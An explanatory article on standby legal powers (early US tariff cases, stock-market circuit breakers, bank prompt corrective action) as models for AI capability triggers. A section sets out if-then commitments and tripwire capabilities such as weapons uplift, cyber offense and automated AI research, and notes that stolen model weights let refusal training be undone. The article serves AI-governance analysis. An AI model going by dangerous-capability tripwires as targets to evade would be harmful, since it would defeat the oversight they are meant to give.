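# Standby legal powers in finance, nuclear safety, public health and war production as models for AI triggers

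## What a standby authority is and why it is proposed for AI

A standby authority is a legal power that a legislature grants in advance and that stays unused until a stated condition occurs or an official declares that it has. Governments have such powers for stock-market crashes, failing banks, nuclear accidents, epidemics and wars. Since 2023, companies, researchers and legislators have proposed similar arrangements for artificial intelligence (AI) that would take effect if AI systems reached a dangerous level of ability.

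An early American example dates from the Napoleonic Wars, when Britain and France each tried to stop the United States from trading with the other. An American ban on imports from both countries expired on 1 May 1810, and Congress passed an act the same day that could revive it. If either country stopped violating American neutral trade, and the President proclaimed that fact, the other had three months to do the same, or the ban would revive against it alone. President Madison proclaimed on 2 November 1810 that France had complied. Britain did not do so in time, and the ban on British goods revived on 2 February 1811. Later that month, officials seized the cargo of the brig *Aurora*, which had just arrived at New Orleans from Liverpool. The dispute led to the Supreme Court's decision in *The Cargo of the Brig Aurora, Burnside, claimant, v. United States* (1813), the earliest of the cases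 on which the American law of such powers is based.

A permanent rule, by contrast, binds from the day it comes into force, whether or not the danger is present. A standby authority places little burden on the people under it until its condition is met, though somebody has to watch for that condition. Legislators who write a law after a crisis have the benefit of hindsight, but by then the damage is under way or already done. A law with an expiry date ends on that date, whatever the circumstances. The original import ban, passed in 1809, was a law of this kind. Congress set it to lapse at the end of a session, extended it once, and then let it expire while the quarrel with both countries continued. The 1810 act tied the ban to an event instead, though the first country still had to change its conduct before 3 March 1811.

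### The parts of a trigger

The trigger of a standby authority is the condition that activates it and the procedure for deciding whether that condition holds. It has six parts, all of which appear in a clause of the 1922 tariff law that the Supreme Court examined in *J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928).

| Part | What it is | In the 1922 tariff clause |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | The quantity or event that the trigger watches | The gap between American and foreign costs of producing an article |
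| Threshold | The value of the signal at which the trigger should fire | A gap that the existing import duty fails to equalise |
| Decider | Whoever finds that the signal has reached the threshold | The President, after an inquiry by the Tariff Commission |
| Power released | What the law then allows or requires | A change in the duty of up to 50 percent of the rate in the law |
| Means | The staff, money and procedures that carry the power out | Commission investigators, public hearings, and customs collectors who applied the new rate after 30 days |
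| Exit rule | When and how the power ends | A duty on the President to modify or end the change once the cost gap altered or closed |

President Coolidge used the clause in May 1924 to raise the duty on barium dioxide from four cents a pound to six, the most the cap allowed. Chief Justice Taft noted in his *Hampton* opinion that the law contained no specific provision by which anyone could call on the President to act. Instead, the President was presumed to keep himself informed through his commission. A trigger can therefore have every part in place and still depend on someone choosing to check whether its conditions are met.

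An automatic trigger takes effect at the threshold without anyone deciding, while a declared trigger first requires a named official to find that the condition holds, as the President had to do in 1810 and 1924.

Either kind can fail in two ways. In a missed trigger, the danger arrives but the power activates too late to matter or not at all. In a false trigger, the power activates without the danger its drafters had in mind. Something close to a false trigger happened under the 1809 import ban, which allowed the President to reopen trade with a country by proclaiming that it had withdrawn its hostile edicts. In April 1809, relying on an arrangement with the British envoy, David Erskine, the President proclaimed that Britain had done so. The British government disavowed the arrangement, and he had to revoke the proclamation. The error lifted a restriction instead of imposing one, but it arose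 as false declarations generally do, because the decider relied on an incorrect report of the event.

Judging a standby power's record means asking whether it triggered when its condition held, whether it did so in time, whether it ever triggered wrongly, and whether it had the intended effect. These questions need separate answers because a power can trigger exactly as written and still come too late if it depends on a lagging signal, one that moves only after the danger has grown. It can also trigger on schedule and achieve little. For example, the ban on British goods came back exactly three months after Madison's proclamation, but the United States and Britain were at war by the summer of 1812.

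### The legal basis in the United States

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws, and a law that takes effect when the President makes a declaration can look like one the President has made. Joseph Ingersoll, counsel for the claimant of the *Aurora*'s cargo, raised this objection. He also argued that the law was unfair, because until 2 February nobody shipping goods from Liverpool could know whether Britain would give way, so even the most careful merchant could not be sure of avoiding the penalty. John Law, on the other side, answered that Congress had handed over no lawmaking power and had only prescribed what evidence would prove a fact. Justice Johnson's opinion rejected the constitutional objection in a few lines. He saw no sufficient reason why Congress should not revive the act "either expressly or conditionally", and he held that the old expiry date did not stop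 Congress from making the act's extension depend on later events. He also ruled against the shippers on timing, holding that the ban returned at once with the force it had on the day it lapsed.

The Supreme Court gave its reasoning eight decades later in *Field v. Clark* (1892), when it upheld a tariff law of 1890. The law let in sugar, molasses, coffee, tea and hides free of duty, but it required the President to suspend the exemption for any exporting country whose taxes on American products he deemed "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable". Congress had already fixed the duties that would then apply, such as three cents a pound on coffee and ten on tea. The importers' counsel argued that anybody can determine whether an event has happened, but that deciding whether a foreign tariff is unreasonable takes judgement, which belongs to Congress. This distinction is close to the one between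 automatic and declared triggers.

The majority rejected the distinction. In its view, Congress had legislated when it declared that the suspension should follow "upon a named contingency", and the President was the "mere agent" who determined whether the event had occurred. He had to form a judgement about foreign tariffs, but once he had made the finding he had to act, and he could choose only how long the suspension lasted. The majority also relied on a century of practice. In 1794 Congress had let President Washington lay an embargo on shipping whenever he thought public safety required it, and an 1866 ban on importing cattle ended wherever officials found no risk of spreading disease. Chief Justice Fuller and Justice Lamar dissented on this point. The Court's answer has lasted, although the importers described the President's role more accurately, since "unreasonable" is hardly a fact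 in the way that a ship's arrival is.

*Hampton* went further, because the 1922 clause let the President work out the new rate of duty as well as decide when it would apply. Taft's opinion allowed this so long as Congress laid down "an intelligible principle" for the official to follow, and equalising production costs was such a principle. He also stated the general rule for standby laws, which is that Congress may let the executive decide when a law takes effect if the timing depends on future conditions and Congress cannot fix it exactly in advance.

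Even judges who want to limit what Congress can delegate still accept this form of law. Justice Neil Gorsuch (2019), dissenting in *Gundy v. United States* with Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Thomas, wrote that once Congress has prescribed the rule for private conduct, it may make the rule's application "depend on executive fact-finding", and he cited the *Aurora* case. He objected to a 2006 statute that set no such condition. It left the Attorney General to decide whether, when and how far to apply registration duties to some 500,000 people convicted of sex offences before it was enacted, and by the Justice Department's own account did not require him to act at all. Gorsuch compared it to a statute that the Court struck down in 1935, which let the President decide whether and how to ban interstate shipments of oil produced above state quotas, without any standard to guide him. A law that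 attaches fixed duties to a defined finding fairly clearly has much older and stronger legal support than one that lets an official decide both whether there is a problem and what to do about it.

A valid finding also activates only the powers that the statute grants. In 2025 President Trump declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The Supreme Court held on 20 February 2026 that the act does not authorize tariffs (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers*, 2026). The vote was 6–3 (Hickey, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*, 2026).

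### If-then commitments

The appeal of a standby rule in AI policy is mostly political. People disagree about whether AI systems capable of causing a catastrophe are close, distant or impossible, and a conditional rule lets them postpone that argument, which they would have to settle before adopting a permanent rule. The AI newsletter Transformer called the approach "worldview-agnostic" during the debate over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill of 2024 that did not become law. Companies would have to write a plan and test their models, but no restrictions would apply unless dangerous capabilities appeared. The rules would then be ready, whereas a legislature that started work at that point might need another 24 months, by the newsletter's estimate, and could finish too late.

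Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, explained it in a primer that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in September 2024. Under such a commitment, if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay releasing or even developing the model if necessary. Capability X is called the tripwire. It is a kind of capability threshold, a level of ability, shown by testing, at which stronger duties apply.

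His worked example is a model that can stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The tripwire is the ability to coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, for instance above 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He pictures someone with a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. Once a model can do this, the developer may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. The developer may store the model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who holds them can undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither release the model nor keep it.

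Most of the six parts are recognisable here. The signal is the result of capability tests, and the means are security measures and teams that try to break the safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment primer doesn't settle who decides, since a company might adopt the commitment or a regulator might impose it. The trigger activates a duty on the developer, whereas under the trade statutes it activated an official's power to change the rules. The closest thing to an exit rule is an escape clause, which would let a company stop complying if a rival outside the scheme came close to building a more capable model.

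Karnofsky expected people who think the danger is imminent to value the commitment for the safeguards it would soon bring, and people who think it is remote to expect it to require little beyond some testing. This is an advantage, but it is easy to agree while the condition looks distant, and nobody learns how firm the agreement is until the safeguards become a burden. Karnofsky conceded that some people who regard the risks as huge and imminent would find the scheme too lax, because no test can fully rule out a hidden capability, and that some enthusiasts for innovation reject any attempt to weigh costs and benefits in advance. He also thought such commitments were poorly suited to harms that build up through many small incidents.

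In a second paper Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed six candidates:

- advising a non-expert on producing and releasing a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction
- helping a moderately resourced state to deploy far more damaging weapons of that kind
- making professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective
- dramatically strengthening a moderately resourced state's cyber operations
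- greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable, previously unknown software flaws
- automating, or dramatically accelerating, AI research itself

A capability qualified only if it was connected to a plausible way of causing harm and might emerge relatively soon. The safeguards against it had to be difficult to adopt, because developers can adopt easy ones immediately. It also had to pose either a non-trivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. Its description had to be specific enough to guide the design of a test.

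That last requirement responds to the main doubt about the approach, that an author can word a condition so that it never forces action. Company frameworks of the time gave grounds for this worry. OpenAI's used the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" for help given to a person with basic training, and Google DeepMind's used "significantly enabling a non-expert". Karnofsky observed that such wording leaves a lot of room for interpretation. The usual tests made the problem worse, because most asked a model questions about chemistry or biology, which is far easier than guiding an amateur through making a weapon. A model that fails such a test is probably safe in that respect, but passing shows very little, and the developer can always reply that the real threshold is higher.

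Karnofsky proposes attaching a "limit eval" to each tripwire, the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. In the weapons example, the model would have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still lack the dangerous ability in the real world, but there would be no practical way left to show this, so the developer should assume a strong possibility that the model has the ability and treat the tripwire as triggered despite the remaining doubt. The Carnegie Endowment primer adds a buffer by making the safeguards due when tests suggest that a model is near the tripwire, before it has clearly crossed it.

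This deals well with a vague threshold but hardly at all with a decider who is reluctant to act. Limit evals are slow and expensive, and a commitment that obliges nobody to run them has the same gap that Taft found in the tariff law. The escape clause is another way for the condition never to bind, and competition between developers would bring it into play. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and he looked to outside auditors and eventually to regulation. Transformer argued that companies ignore promises that nobody makes them keep, and cited reports of rushed safety testing at OpenAI. It said the law should compel developers to write such commitments and follow them, as SB 1047 would have done, but called it premature to put particular tripwires into statute while so little was known about which capabilities to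 look for or how to test for them.

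## Automatic halts: stock-market circuit breakers

A stock-market circuit breaker is an automatic trigger that stops all trading when prices fall by a set amount. The American version dates from 1988, and by the end of March 2020 it had halted the market on five days.

### How the American rule works

The stock exchanges write the rule, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal market regulator, approves it. The signal is the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. The rule compares the index's value during the day with the previous day's close and has three thresholds.

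| Level | Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | At or after 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 percent | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 2 | 13 percent | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 3 | 20 percent | Trading ends for the day | Trading ends for the day |

The late-afternoon exception lets the market close normally at 4 p.m. Levels 1 and 2 can each halt trading only once a day, so if the market reopens and hovers around a 7 percent loss, trading does not stop again unless the loss reaches 13 percent.

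Computers carry out most of the sequence, which the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes in detail. Before the market opens, a central data processor calculates the index values that would mark falls of 7, 13 and 20 percent that day. From 9:30 a.m. it receives a new index value every second. When the fall reaches 7 percent, the processor sends a breach message, and each exchange sends a halt message for every stock it lists. Fifteen minutes later the listing exchanges send messages to resume, then hold reopening auctions that match the waiting orders for each stock at a single price. Other exchanges do not trade a stock until its listing exchange has reopened it.

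Exchange staff mostly keep each other informed. Whenever a halt looked likely in March 2020, the New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call with other exchanges, regulators and clearing houses, and kept the line open until every stock was trading again. Some exchanges accepted new orders during the halt and queued them for the reopening. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where S&P 500 futures trade, did not receive the stock market's data feed, so its staff stopped trading by hand when they heard the announcement on the call. This took about a minute each time, and roughly 4,400 contracts were traded during these delays.

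### Setting the thresholds, 1987 to 2012

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6 percent. A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady reported that disorder had interrupted trading once the market ran out of buyers. It recommended planned halts, since the alternative was "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". The SEC approved the first circuit-breaker rule exactly a year after the crash.

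That rule set its thresholds in points on the Dow. A fall of 250 points stopped trading for an hour and a fall of 400 points stopped it for two, which at the time meant declines of 12 and 19 percent. But stock prices rose while the thresholds stayed fixed, and by July 1996 the same falls were only 4.5 and 7 percent. The exchanges had halved the length of the halts by the time they raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points in early 1997.

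The circuit breaker first halted trading on 27 October 1997. At 2:36 p.m. the Dow was down 350 points, or 4.54 percent, and trading stopped for half an hour. Within 24 minutes of the restart, the index had lost another 200 points and reached the second threshold. Because this happened in the last hour of trading, the market closed for the day.

SEC staff concluded that the thresholds were far too low. The Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945, and the staff found little evidence of the shortage of buyers that would have justified a halt. By their account, this was a false trigger. The threshold was set in points, so as the Dow rose, an ordinary bad day became enough to reach it, without anyone making a mistake on the day.

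In April 1998 the exchanges switched to percentage thresholds of 10, 20 and 30 percent, which turned out to be too high. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow dropped about 9 percent between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. and rebounded within minutes. Some stocks traded for as little as a penny. The circuit breaker did not trigger, and even a 10 percent fall would not have triggered it, because the 1998 rule allowed no halt at that level after 2:30 p.m. According to *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers* (2020), by the exchange IEX, the consensus afterwards was that a halt would have been better.

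The current thresholds date from a revision the SEC approved in 2012. The exchanges replaced the Dow with the broader S&P 500, recalculated the trigger values every day instead of every quarter, shortened the halts to 15 minutes and moved the cut-off to 3:25 p.m. The revision remained a pilot for a decade, until the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) made it permanent. To provide some protection against another drift, the order also requires the exchanges to report to the SEC within six months of any halt and to review the rule after any market fall of more than 5 percent. The most important trading firms must also take part in a test every year.

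### The four halts of March 2020

The market did not hit any of the 2012 thresholds until the Covid-19 pandemic reached the United States. It then hit the 7 percent threshold four times in eight trading days.

| Date | Halt began (Eastern time) | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01 percent | −7.6 percent |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58 percent | −9.5 percent |
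| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18 percent | −12 percent |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83 percent | −5.2 percent |

The halt mechanism worked. More than 9,000 stocks and funds stopped trading promptly each time, and every stock in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. Some options trades still went through during the halts, and the options exchanges later cancelled about 5,000 of them.

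It is harder to tell whether the halts calmed investors. The SEC asked the exchanges to investigate, and they formed the MWCB Working Group with advisers from large investment and trading firms, including BlackRock and Citadel Securities. The group measured how much quoted prices jumped from one second to the next. The jumps were unusually large on the four days, but after the reopening they quickly fell to about the level of other turbulent days that spring. The opening and reopening auctions together were about as large as ordinary opening auctions in January 2020, which suggested that the halts had not driven buyers and sellers away. The group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm.

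The SEC accepted the second half of this conclusion but called the evidence for the first half inconclusive. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening bell, which left almost no earlier trading to compare with what followed. Prices are also normally most volatile at the start of the day, so they might have settled without a halt. For some stocks, volatility increased after trading reopened. The SEC recognised that better evidence would be hard to get, because halts are rare and happen only when markets are already in turmoil.

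Other studies of the same four days also found mixed results. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, found that selling pressure eased and returns stabilised after the halts, but the gap between buying and selling prices widened, Investment Executive reported. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that both volatility and this gap increased immediately after reopening, though trading volume also rose and buyers returned to the stocks that had fallen hardest. Hui Chen, a finance professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), doubts that the halts were needed. He saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached the threshold, according to Vereckey's article for MIT's business school, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. Investors had good reason to think that companies were worth less in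 March 2020, and a rule triggered by price alone cannot distinguish a justified fall from a panic.

### China, January 2016

China's securities regulator introduced a circuit breaker in January 2016, after extreme price swings in 2015. It was based on the CSI 300, an index of 300 major stocks listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. If the index fell 5 percent from the previous close, trading stopped for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall closed the market for the day.

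The index reached both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule. After the 15-minute halt at the first threshold, it reached the second in only seven minutes of trading (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*). On 7 January the index reached both again, and the whole session lasted 30 minutes. The regulator suspended the rule the same day.

The Chinese design closely resembled the one that had failed in New York in 1997, when the two thresholds had shrunk to about 4.5 and 7 percent and the second ended the day's trading. American officials and exchanges had come to suspect that this design added to the selling. The thresholds were low and close together, so anyone still holding stock after the first halt risked being unable to sell until the next day. The Chinese thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with six for the first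 two levels of the current American rule, and Chinese prices also swing more widely in normal times. Chen argues that China should therefore have set a wider band than the United States, but it set a narrower one.

*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, a study of the two days, found that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed the adjustment of prices to new information, and contributed to more volatility and speculation. This happened even though the rule had activated on time and at the right values.

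### The magnet effect

A halt that traders expect may speed up the price fall that triggers it. Traders who fear being unable to sell during the halt will sell beforehand, which pushes the price closer to the threshold and gives others more reason to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect.

In a theoretical model, Subrahmanyam's *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994) showed that the prospect of a halt causes people to trade earlier than would otherwise suit them. This crowding can make prices more variable and price movements larger. He also considered a halt that covers both a large market and a smaller one linked to it. As the halt approaches, traders move from the large market to the small one, so prices become steadier in the large market and more volatile in the small one.

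*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) sets out a fuller mechanism. Its model has two groups of investors, one more optimistic than the other about what a stock will pay. In normal trading, the optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy extra stock, and the price is an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by their wealth. A closure makes borrowing dangerous because investors who have borrowed cannot sell if bad news arrives while the market is shut. The optimists therefore pay off their loans before the closure, and the price has to fall until the pessimists are willing to put all their wealth into the stock. The price then depends only on the pessimists' valuation, however small their share of the wealth. Investors foresee this, so the price weakens before it reaches the threshold.

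The 2017 version's figures allow a simple illustration. Suppose a quarter of the trading day has passed and the stock has a fundamental value of 100. The optimists think it is worth about 100, and the pessimists, whose forecast is lower by 2 percent a day, think it is worth about 98.50. If the optimists hold 90 percent of the wealth, the price is about 99.85 in an uninterrupted market, but 98.50 if the market is about to close for the day.

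Now suppose that trading stops when the price reaches 95. Without the fear of a closure, the fundamental value would have to drop to about 95.14 before the price got there. With it, a drop to about 96.45 is enough. Bad news worth roughly 3.6 percent then sets off a halt that would otherwise have taken news worth 4.9 percent. (This arithmetic holds each group's share of the wealth fixed, whereas in the full model the optimists lose ground as the price falls.)

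In the full model, the stock's daily volatility peaks at about 3.2 percent without a circuit breaker. With one, it reaches 6 percent at the threshold if a quarter of the day has passed, but only 4.5 percent if three quarters have, because a later closure locks investors in for less time. Chen and colleagues therefore warn that a regulator who picks a threshold by counting how often the market fell that far when there was no breaker will underestimate how often the breaker will fire.

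The model probably exaggerates the danger of the American rule. In the model, a halt stops trading for the rest of the day, as China's rule did after a 7 percent fall, whereas a Level 1 halt in the United States lasts only 15 minutes. The 2017 version also assumes a market without imperfections, so it leaves out the main argument for a halt, which is that panicking investors lack information and need time to gather it.

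Evidence from real trading is limited because halts are so rare. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noted in a review that researchers have therefore relied on theoretical models, with mixed results. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by using records of S&P 500 futures trades from 2013 to 2020 to measure how trading changes as the market approaches a threshold, whether or not it gets there. As the market neared the threshold, volatility and trading volume rose and sharp drops became more likely, with volatility rising faster close to the threshold. These results fit the model, although large falls tend to bring heavy, volatile trading even without a circuit breaker.

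The MWCB Working Group, by contrast, concluded that the 7 and 13 percent thresholds did not draw the market down toward them. It was responding to an advisory subcommittee that had cited China's experience in 2016 and recommended raising the first threshold back to 10 percent. The group pointed out that the S&P 500 fell no further than 6.07 percent on 11 March 2020 and 12.18 percent on 16 March. On the other halt days, the index bottomed out at levels unrelated to any threshold.

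These are fair counterexamples to a strong magnet effect, but they provide little evidence about a weak one. The model predicts that selling speeds up as a halt approaches, and on three of the four days there was hardly any trading before the halt. On 16 March the market had been open for one second. Only the 18 March halt provides a real test, and a single case is very limited evidence. The index started dropping around 10:45 a.m. that day and took more than two hours to reach a 7 percent loss.

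One possible remedy is to change what triggers a halt. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, another theoretical study, found that a halt triggered by a set level of volatility, instead of a set price, would weaken the magnet effect. Chen has likewise suggested that regulators look for direct signs of disorderly trading. Either approach would give traders a less obvious target, but would be harder to check than a simple percentage. If regulators had to judge whether trading was disorderly, the trigger would no longer be automatic.

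### Many small triggers at once

American markets have other circuit breakers besides the market-wide rule, and these can interfere with it. After the Flash Crash, the exchanges began halting any individual stock for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes. This produced too many halts in large stocks, some caused by erroneous trades, and the auctions that restarted trading worked poorly, according to a presentation by the Jacobs Levy Center (2023), a finance research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

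Limit up–limit down replaced these halts starting in 2013. It blocks trades outside a moving band around each stock's recent price, and trading in the stock pauses if the price stays stuck at the edge of the band. According to WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*, the band was first approved at 5 percent for large stocks and 10 percent for others, doubled at the opening and close.

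On 24 August 2015 there were many of these single-stock pauses. The S&P 500 fell less than 6 percent that day, so the market-wide breaker was not triggered, and individual stocks stopped and restarted separately while the rest of the market kept trading. Such pauses can also distort the index that triggers the market-wide breaker. A paused stock has no current price, so the more stocks pause, the less the index reflects the market. After that day, the company that calculates the S&P 500 switched to consolidated prices, which draw on trading at all the exchanges. The MWCB Working Group thought this had probably made the index more accurate before the halts of March 2020.

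A different conflict appeared in 2020, when one safeguard hid information that investors needed to prepare for another. Futures on the S&P 500 trade overnight and normally indicate where stocks will open. CME did not let them fall more than 5 percent overnight, and they reached that limit before the halts of 9, 12 and 16 March. Investors therefore could not tell whether stocks would open 5 percent down or beyond the 7 percent threshold. CME widened its overnight limit to 7 percent in October 2020. It also arranged for futures to restart five minutes before stocks during a market-wide halt, so that there would be a price to guide the reopening.

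One trigger may also strengthen the magnet effect of another. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined stocks that hit their own upper price limits during a market collapse. On one measure, the magnet effect of those limits increased sixfold when the index came within 3 percent of the market-wide threshold. The sample is small, but the result suggests that testing each trigger separately would miss part of the risk.

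### What automatic firing depends on

An automatic trigger needs a signal that people trust enough to act on without checking. The S&P 500 is public, updates every second and covers enough companies that a freak trade in one hardly moves it. The MWCB Working Group considered using a traded fund that follows the index instead, but rejected the idea because a sudden rush of orders can distort the price of any single product. In December 2020, such a rush pushed one large fund from about $365 to $378 and back to $367.50 in less than a second. But the S&P 500 depends on one company to calculate it, and in 2021 the index had no fully independent backup.

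The halt also causes little disruption. Like the automatic shutdown of a nuclear reactor, it takes effect before anyone has diagnosed the cause, so some halts will be unnecessary. But each one stops trading for only 15 minutes, and falls of 7 percent are rare. The S&P 500 fell that far during the day only 16 times between 1962 and early 2021. The limited disruption explains why the SEC could make the rule permanent on evidence that it did no apparent harm, without proof that it calmed the market. A longer or more damaging interruption would need a much stronger case.

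The exit rule is also automatic. When the halt began at 12:56:17 p.m. on 18 March 2020, the exchanges immediately announced that trading would resume at 1:11:17. Nobody had to certify that the danger had passed, and nobody could extend the halt out of caution. Knowing how soon they can trade again also gives investors less reason to sell before a halt. The 20 percent threshold lacks this assurance because it closes the market until the next trading day. The falls of March 2020 were far smaller than 20 percent, and when the SEC approved the permanent rule, it had no data on how traders would behave as the market approached that threshold.

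## Bank capital rules: mandatory intervention and adjustable buffers

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that belongs to its owners, so losses reduce it before they reach depositors. A capital ratio divides that capital by the bank's assets. The leverage ratio counts all assets at full value, while a risk-weighted ratio counts safer assets at less.

Three standby mechanisms use capital ratios. American law makes regulators intervene in stages as a bank's ratios fall. Certain bonds convert into shares or lose all their value when the bank that issued them runs short of capital. The countercyclical buffer is a capital requirement for a whole banking system, which officials raise during lending booms and lower in a crisis. Capital ratios come from accounts that banks draw up themselves, usually once a quarter, whereas stock-market circuit breakers use public prices monitored every second.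 Officials also have more to decide when a capital ratio falls than when a circuit breaker is triggered.

### The American ladder

Congress created prompt corrective action in 1991, after the savings and loan crisis, because regulators had been slow to use powers they already held. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991), a study by Congress's audit agency, looked at 72 banks that had trouble meeting minimum capital standards. In about half the cases, supervision neither raised the bank's capital nor corrected the underlying problem. The three federal regulators had wide discretion and tended to work informally with banks. GAO judged that they could and should have taken stronger action in 37 of the 72 cases, and found that banks were more likely to improve when regulators acted more forcefully.

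Regulators are biased toward inaction because closing a bank causes immediate losses, and they take the blame. If they wait, the bank may recover, and if it doesn't, the extra cost comes later and falls on the deposit insurance fund.

The 1991 law sorts every insured bank into one of five capital categories. A bank must hold capital of at least 8 percent of its risk-weighted assets and have a leverage ratio of at least 4 percent, according to *Minimum capital requirements* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Regulators also apply two narrower risk-weighted ratios, and a bank that misses any of these minimums is undercapitalised.

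| Category | Total risk-weighted ratio | Leverage ratio | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10 percent or more | 5 percent or more | No special duties |
| Adequately capitalised | 8 percent or more | 4 percent or more | Limits on deposits obtained through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8 percent | Below 4 percent | A plan to restore capital, and limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6 percent | Below 3 percent | At least one stronger measure from a list in the law |
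| Critically undercapitalised | Any | Tangible equity of 2 percent of total assets or less | A receiver within 90 days, with narrow exceptions |

Under the U.S. Code, no bank may pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalised. A bank that becomes undercapitalised generally has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital, and the regulator generally has 60 days to rule on it. Any company that controls the bank must guarantee the plan, up to 5 percent of the bank's assets. The guarantee lasts until the bank has been adequately capitalised, on average, in each of four consecutive quarters. Until the regulator accepts the plan, the bank cannot increase its assets, and it needs approval to open branches or enter new lines of business.

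The next stage applies to significantly undercapitalised banks and to those that fail to produce or carry out an acceptable plan. The regulator must take at least one measure from a list that includes ordering the bank to sell new shares or merge, capping the interest it pays on deposits, making it shrink, and having it dismiss directors and senior executives. The share sale or merger and the interest cap are among the defaults, which the regulator can omit only after determining that they would not help. The bank cannot pay bonuses to senior executives without the regulator's written approval.

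Once a bank is critically undercapitalised, the regulator has 90 days to appoint a receiver, who takes over the bank and winds it up. The regulator can choose another course only if the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, agrees and the regulator documents why that course is better. That decision lapses after 90 days unless the regulator makes it again. The regulator must appoint a receiver if the bank is still critically undercapitalised, on average, during the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it first reached that state. The only exception is for a bank that meets several conditions, such as positive net worth, and that the heads of the regulator and the FDIC both certify as viable.

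Crossing the threshold obliges officials to act, and the deadline makes closure the default. A regulator who wants to keep a critically undercapitalised bank open must repeatedly justify that in writing. If the bank's failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million, the agency's inspector general must normally explain within six months what went wrong, including in the agency's own supervision.

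### The test of 2008 to 2010

American banks were mostly healthy for the rule's first 15 years, and none failed between June 2004 and January 2007. More than 300 failed between then and early 2011, costing the insurance fund almost $60 billion.

GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), a review that Congress ordered, tracked the banks that fell into the three lowest capital categories, or failed, between January 2006 and September 2010. It compared losses from failed banks that had gone through prompt corrective action with losses from those that had not. It also tested whether other financial measures would have given earlier warning, used reports on 136 failures to find when regulators had first acted, and surveyed experts on possible reforms.

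569 banks fell into the three lowest categories. By the end of the period, 270 of them had failed and 223 were still undercapitalised or on the FDIC's list of problem banks. Another 46 had dissolved, mostly through mergers, at little or no cost to the fund. Only 30 were open and out of trouble. A further 25 banks failed without entering the process.

All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money. The median loss was 27.7 percent of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1 percent for the 25 banks that failed without going through prompt corrective action. After GAO adjusted for the banks' condition before they failed, prompt corrective action was associated with losses 1 to 3 percentage points lower, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

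Many failing banks also skipped the first stage of intervention. Of the 270 banks that went through the process and failed, 108 were already significantly (69) or critically (39) undercapitalised when they entered it. Nearly half of the 270 failed within two quarters of entering. A bank's plan is due in 45 days and its review can take 60 more, so the plan is of little use to a bank that fails within a few months.

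### Why capital is a lagging signal

A bank's capital falls only after other things have gone wrong. Borrowers first miss payments. The bank then has to recognise that it will not recover the loans, and its earnings absorb some of the losses before its capital does. The regulator learns of the fall from a quarterly report the bank prepares.

Signs of trouble appeared earlier in the banks' loans. At the end of 2007, bad loans and repossessed property made up 3.18 percent of assets at banks that later failed and 1 percent at comparable healthy banks. A year later the figures were 8.66 and 2.19 percent. In early 2008, commercial property accounted for 59 percent of lending at the banks that failed and 39 percent at the others. GAO's model combined capital with measures of earnings, bad loans, funding and easily sold assets. Using data from the first quarter of 2008, it estimated an average 20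 percent chance of failure within a year for the banks that would fail without triggering the process, compared with about 3 percent for healthy banks.

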